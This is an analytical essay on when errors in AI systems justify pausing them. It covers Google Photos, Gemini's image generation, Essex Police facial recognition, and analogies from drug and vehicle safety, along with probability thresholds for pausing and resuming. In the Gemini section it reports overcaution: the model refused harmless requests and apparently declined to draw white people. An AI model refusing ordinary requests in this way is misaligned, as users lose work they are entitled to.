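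Outsiders couldn't measure how often Google Photos labeled Black people as gorillas, because Google had blocked the label. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images in which searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" found nothing, though searches for baboons and orangutans worked. When The New York Times tried 44 images five years later, the app couldn't find baboons or orangutans either, so the restriction seems to have grown.

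Google told the newspaper that the benefit of labelling apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". That is a fair judgment about the label, but removing it didn't fix whatever had caused the error. Years after the incident, Google's Nest security camera misidentified some Black people as animals in internal testing, according to a person who worked at the company then. Google fixed that fault before customers had the product.

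### Gemini's images of people

Google acted on far more evidence when it paused images of people in its Gemini chatbot in February 2024, about three weeks after launching the feature. According to Gizmodo (2024), users had posted pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* dates the pause to 22 February.

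A Google senior vice president explained the next day what had gone wrong (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

Anyone could repeat the requests and change the group named in them, so users were already running a rough paired test. The harm was small compared with that of a wrongful arrest, and I doubt that the third premise was true. But Google knew the cause and knew the errors would continue. At a 95% probability of a real fault, *h*/*c* only has to exceed about 0.05. The pause was also narrow, since Gemini could still make pictures of anything except people.

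Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned but didn't say what result would be good enough. Google began letting users generate images of people again in August 2024, starting with paying customers and using a newer image model.

### Essex Police's pause

Essex Police uses cameras in vans to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people it is looking for. On 19 October 2024 in Southend, the cameras scanned 39,401 faces and officers approached one person who wasn't on the list. According to *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the official record by the detective superintendent who authorises the cameras, the force investigated without pausing their use. The force found that somebody had put a thumbnail on the watchlist instead of the original photograph, and the supplier, Corsight, changed the software to reject such images.

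Three more false alerts followed in August 2025. On the 18th, the software accepted a tiny image that it should have rejected, so the earlier repair hadn't fully worked. On the 23rd, a match scored 55.19, just above the threshold of 55. On the 26th, a profile picture of a missing child scored 75.46 against the wrong person. The force stopped using the cameras that day.

If the force had used the cameras evenly through the year, the probability of three of its four false alerts falling within nine days by chance would be less than 1%. Something had probably changed, even if it was only how often the force sent the vans out.

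The force has given two reasons for the pause. Jennings links its date to the false alerts but also lists a pause among the responses to a University of Cambridge study that had found a racial disparity. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) mentions only the study. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* wrongly attributes the pause to an audit by the ICO, the data protection regulator. Essex had paused before the audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), and Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* dates the audit to November.

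The date suggests that the false alerts triggered the pause and that the study was a reason to prolong it. Either way, the force didn't pause over one error.

In the Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past the cameras. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the software, at the police's threshold, recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It recognised Black people more often than white people, by about ten percentage points, so an offender was more likely to be caught if he was Black.

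False matches were rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. If errors happened at random, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence of a second disparity, and a larger test could easily overturn it. But Jennings goes too far in summarising the study as finding no disparity in incorrect identification.

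The National Physical Laboratory then tested the same company's software on footage from London and South Wales. At the same threshold, the software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This eight-point gap was in the same direction as the gap of about ten points in the earlier study. The force treated the two studies as conflicting, but they differ mainly in whether chance could explain the gap. The county's data ethics committee sensibly advised the force not to ignore either study, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

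Police had made 120 arrests with the cameras in about a year, or ten a month, so we estimate that the seven-month pause led to roughly 70 fewer arrests with them. Officers would have found some of those people anyway. But the number could also be higher, since police made 38 arrests in May 2026 alone after bringing the cameras back (Your Thurrock's *Essex Police make 38 Live Facial Recognition arrests in May* (2026)).

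The pause prevented about two false alerts if we assume the previous year's average rate, or about 70 if we assume the rate of those nine days in August. Nobody could have known in August which rate would continue, so a short pause to find out was easy to defend. It became harder to defend on those grounds once the force had found the causes and tightened the settings. According to the minutes, the software was rejecting poor images by November. After that, the main reason to stay paused was the gap in correct identifications, which the force could also have studied with the cameras on.

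### Single events in medicine and road safety

Under US rules for clinical trials, a drug company must report a single case of a serious and unexpected reaction if the reaction is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. If patients often suffer the event anyway, as elderly people suffer heart attacks, the company must report it when a comparison shows that it is more common among those taking the drug. The evidence required depends on how often the event happens without the drug. Similarly, how strongly an AI failure suggests bias depends on how often an unbiased system would produce the same failure.

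Under 2005 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, one well-documented case can be a signal about a drug already on sale, especially if the patient recovered after stopping the drug and fell ill again after restarting it (a positive rechallenge). A signal is a reason to investigate and doesn't establish that the drug is harmful.

A single case can also stop a clinical trial. In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused trials of its Covid-19 vaccine worldwide after one British participant developed a serious neurological illness. The British trial resumed within a week, after an independent review, while the American trial took more than six weeks to resume. Every week of delay was harmful in a pandemic, but continuing might have harmed healthy volunteers.

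US vehicle law usually requires more than one failure. In 1975 a federal appeals court considered General Motors truck wheels that had broken, often under camper bodies too heavy for them. It held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers "a significant number of failures" in normal operation. The number only has to be more than trivial, and what qualifies depends on how comparable parts perform and how much the part matters for safety. Failures from misuse count if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. By the same reasoning, a vendor couldn't excuse its face-search software by blaming hurried officers, because their haste is foreseeable.

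The same court ruled in 1977 that a fault causing engine fires was a safety defect even if few more fires were likely. The severity of the harm therefore makes it easier to show that a defect is dangerous, but the government must still show that the defect exists.

One crash may be enough to reveal a software fault that affects a whole fleet. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, which shared the same fault, even though it estimated that such a crash might recur only once in 10 million to 100 million miles.

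Bias is harder to establish from a single error than the faults in these other cases. The crash showed what was wrong with the taxi, and a rechallenge, in which a patient takes a drug again, can show that the drug made them ill. Rerunning a failed input can likewise show that an AI system causes the failure, but not that the person's group does. That requires a paired test, which changes only the group. Such a test is easy to run when a name in a prompt signals the group, but impossible with a real face.

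The man arrested for the distant burglary is an example. He and the person the software confused him with were both of South Asian heritage, but that alone isn't evidence of bias, because false matches usually occur between people of the same ethnic group, whichever group that is. His case shows that a false match can lead to an innocent man being held in a cell, but it doesn't show that this happens more often to South Asian people.

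### Dangerous systems and biased systems

One error may justify pausing a system because it is dangerous, without justifying the claim that it is biased. Suppose a tester starts with three possibilities: the system is biased against group B, it is unreliable for everyone, or it is sound. The tester picks one group B case at random, and the system fails it.

| | Probability before | Chance of failing the case | Probability after |
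|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against group B | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| Unreliable for everyone | 20% | 10% | 54% |
| Sound | 70% | 1% | 19% |

The tester should now think there is an 81% chance that something is seriously wrong with the system, but only a 27% chance that it is biased. If a pause would help against either fault, *h*/*c* has to exceed only about 0.23 to justify one. If we counted only the harm from bias, the ratio would have to exceed 2.7. A pause can therefore be justified even if nobody has shown that the system is biased.

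The distinction also affects what the company can honestly announce, and may affect how it fixes the system. It can say that it has paused the system because of a dangerous error and is testing whether some groups face a higher risk. If it announces that the system is biased and the tests find no difference between groups, people may conclude that the pause was a mistake, even if it prevented several injuries. Better training data might fix software that confuses Black faces with each other, while a compulsory second check might be more useful if the software confuses faces from all groups.

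A system can also be biased without being dangerous enough to pause. In Essex, the best-supported disparity was that the software recognised Black people on the watchlist more reliably. That is unequal treatment and deserves correction, but it didn't lead officers to pursue innocent people. False alerts did, but there were only four, too few to show which groups they affected most.

### What should end a pause

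By the same calculation, the company should resume using the system when *p*, the probability that it is biased, falls below *c* / (*h* + *c*). Here *h* is the harm of leaving a biased system on, and *c* is the harm of pausing an unbiased one. If *h* is three times *c*, the threshold is 25%. Suppose *p* starts at 53%, and the company runs a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. One clean result lowers *p* to about 22%, so the company can resume. If *h* is nine times *c*, the threshold is 10%, and the company needs two independent clean results.

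In practice, whoever orders a pause should set the conditions for ending it at the start, before anyone knows which result would be convenient:

- a reproducible cause, and a repair that works on the original case and others like it
- a test of the exact version and settings that will return to use, large enough to rule out a harmful difference between groups
- a count of errors after the return, with a number that would trigger another pause
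- a date when the pause lapses unless someone gives reasons to renew it

Essex Police met some of these. It traced the false alerts, changed the image settings and promised quarterly reviews by age, sex and ethnicity. It also asked Corsight to reduce the gap in identifications, and Corsight said it had made progress. But the steps Essex Police lists don't include an independent test of the adjusted software.

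The force resumed scanning in April 2026 at the same threshold of 55. By late July it had scanned 353,000 faces, with 57 arrests and no false matches, according to Corsight. This is only weak evidence that the repairs worked, because false alerts were already rare. Jennings records four in 2,586,230 faces before the pause, or about one in 650,000. At that rate, there would be a 58% chance of no false alerts in 353,000 faces even if nobody had repaired anything.

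The conclusion depends on how many faces were scanned in the earlier period. A June 2026 web page by Essex Police gives that total as "more than 108,000" for the same 76 deployments and the same four false alerts. This can't be right, because the force had already reported more than 383,000 match attempts in 2025, when it had had only one false alert. If it were right, we would have expected about 13 false alerts since the return, and having none would be impressive. On the larger total, which is much more plausible, the force will need to scan about two million faces without a false alert before it has good evidence of an improvement.

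A pause can also become permanent. Google removed a label in 2015 as an emergency measure, and eight years later users still couldn't search for monkeys in Google Photos. The loss was so small that permanent removal may have been the right choice. But a company that pauses a more useful system indefinitely has in effect withdrawn that system, and should need the stronger evidence that withdrawal requires.
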